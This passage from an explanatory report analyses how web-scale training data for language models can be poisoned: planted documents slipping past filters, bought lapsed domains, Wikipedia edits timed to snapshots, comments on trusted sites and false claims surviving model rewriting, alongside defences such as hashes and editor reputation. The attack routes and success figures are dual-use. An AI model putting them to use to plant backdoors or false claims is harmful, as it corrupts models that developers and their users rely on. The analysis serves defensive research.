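This changes how developers should judge a filter. Suppose that a filter reduced planted text from 0.001% of a corpus to 0.0001%. That sounds thorough, but Olmo 3's web text had 9.7 billion documents after the removal of duplicates, and 0.0001% of those is 9,700 documents, nearly 40 times the 250 that were enough in the gibberish experiment. What matters is how many planted documents get through:

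documents left = documents planted × (1 − share caught)

To leave fewer than 250 planted documents, a filter must catch more than 90% of them if there are 2,500, or more than 99% if there are 25,000. This required catch rate does not depend on the size of the corpus or on the percentage of it that the filter removes. A blocklist could remove 1% of a crawl and miss every planted document. False alarms are less of a problem, because a developer with billions of documents can do without 0.1% of the good ones.

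Catching 99% of planted text by its wording may be unrealistic. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of filters that look for unusual examples, with 100 planted examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. The planted examples were natural-looking questions and answers, and most versions of the filters found none of them. The best version missed most of them, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.378 out of 1. The test used fine-tuning examples, not web pages. Unusual text is probably harder to recognise in a web crawl, because a crawl is more varied.

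However, the figure of 250 does not apply directly to comments, and nobody has shown that 250 comments could change a finished chatbot. The planted documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. Random characters are also much easier to filter out than a fluent opinion. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, even the lowest planted share was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments, and little of its effect remained after instruction tuning.

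### Addresses and articles that change after earning trust

An attacker can also buy a trusted web address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten datasets that list the addresses of images for users to download themselves. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the ten datasets.

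The team bought some of these names, served no images and counted the requests. More than 800 downloads over six months could have received planted images. The team also looked for signs of earlier attacks in two of the datasets and found none.

Common Crawl distributes the text it saved, so buying a website's address does not change pages already in the archive, but it can affect later crawls. The new owner inherits the links that other websites made to the old site, and probably also the address's centrality and its place on any list of good sites.

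A malicious Wikipedia edit can end up in training data even if it lasts only a few minutes. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but many developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever an article contained when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues found the copying schedule predictable enough that an attacker could have gotten malicious edits into the snapshot for an estimated 6.5% of English articles. Of the other language editions they studied, 63% were more exposed than the English one.

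The team made no edits of its own, so it based the estimate on records of past edits. The estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing, and the researchers consider an attack on that scale unlikely. An attack one hundredth that size would still affect several thousand articles.

### Which defences have been adopted

Six of the ten image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The most popular download program can now reject images whose hash does not match. This strict provenance check also rejects images with harmless changes. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Many of those that no longer matched had probably only changed size or format. Three later datasets, including RefinedWeb, came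 out without hashes.

Wikimedia has also changed its snapshots. *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2025) describes new exports with hashes, which let a developer confirm that nobody altered a file after publication. The hashes don't protect against bad edits made before the snapshot. To counter those edits, Carlini and colleagues had recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

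Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a move from two snapshots a month to one, but mentions neither of these defences. Less frequent snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but a bad edit that gets into one stays in the latest snapshot for longer.

Another defence is to assess the editor as well as the website. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's data to companies, attaches the editor's record to each version of an article, along with a model's estimate of how likely other editors are to undo the change. In the company's example, an editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify a table in the article on the 2024 Olympics, and the model estimated a 72% chance that the edit would be undone. A filter that accepted edits from experienced editors would keep this version, while one based on the model's estimate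 would probably drop it. The company warns that a single edit cannot establish trust, whoever made it. It does not report how many planted edits these signals would catch.

A general web crawl has no comparable fix, because a web page has no approved original to check against and its owner may legitimately rewrite all of it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". The guidance suggests trusting material only when it appears on many websites. That would stop someone who controls a single site, but propaganda networks and state media already spread copies of their text across many hosts. The rule could therefore favour them over a newspaper with an exclusive report.

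### Claims that survive machine rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes planted text. They took pages that had passed every filter and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| What had to survive | Pages tested | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters and their trigger phrase | 257 | 1.2% |
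| A word-for-word repetition after a trigger phrase | 310 | 1.0% |
| The trigger phrase for a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore defends well against planted behaviour that depends on an exact string, but poorly against false claims, because a faithful paraphrase preserves them. The harmful answers also survived in 70% of cases, although they usually lost their trigger. If the 65.3% applies to all planted comments, rewriting would lower the share of crawled pages that deliver a claim from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

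Rewriting also removes evidence about the author, such as an odd style or wording shared with hundreds of other comments. The new style may even help the claim pass a later content filter, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages to sound like Wikipedia raised the pages' quality scores.

A source filter can still work if the developer applies it before rewriting the text, or records each paragraph's origin and keeps that record with the paraphrase. The record should also name the rewriting model, because that model could pass on its own traits through subliminal learning.

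### The failed route through advertisements

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on trusted websites, but Graf and colleagues found that advertisements from automated networks don't reach a corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. Like the text of the Glassbridge news pages, the advertisements load through scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so about 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

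The team also loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most advertisements then appeared in separate frames, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained ordinary text, but this was Google's suggested topics and stray computer code, with nothing written by an advertiser.

The study left out sponsored articles, which a publisher places on its own pages. These look like any other article to a crawler, so the invented Harbour Courier piece about flood barriers could still reach a corpus.

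### What each filter would catch

The results for comments and advertisements below come from measurements, while the other entries are inferences from how the filters work.

| Planted text | Filter by host | Content filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a reputable site | Misses it | Misses it if the whole page scores well | 5.5% of pages pass |
| Page on a lapsed address | Misses it until someone updates the rating | Catches only suspicious wording | Little better than the content filter |
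| Wikipedia edit before a snapshot | Misses it | May catch vandalism, but not a plausible falsehood | Little better than the content filter |
| False claim after rewriting | Misses it if the original site was trusted | Misses most fluent claims | Little better than either |
| Advertisement from a network | Not needed | Not needed | Text extraction leaves it out |

Adding the host filter to the content filter doesn't help against an attacker who uses only trusted sites, because the host filter misses everything the attacker plants. If each filter missed 10% of planted text and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss only 1%, but against this attacker they miss as much as the content filter does alone. A developer who exempts trusted sites from content filtering would do even worse.

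A source filter would be more useful here if it judged the writer rather than the host, which on Wikipedia means judging the editor's account. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from the article. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that anyone can comment on, and comparing successive crawls of a page to find new comments. They did not test any of these defences. WordPress runs on about 85% of the pages with comments, so software that recognised its comment sections could address much of the problem.

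Removing every comment would also remove a lot of harmless informal writing, including dialects already rare in filtered corpora. A developer could instead keep the comments, label them as written by unknown authors and give them a lower mixture weight. But the model could still learn a planted claim if it appears in enough comments.
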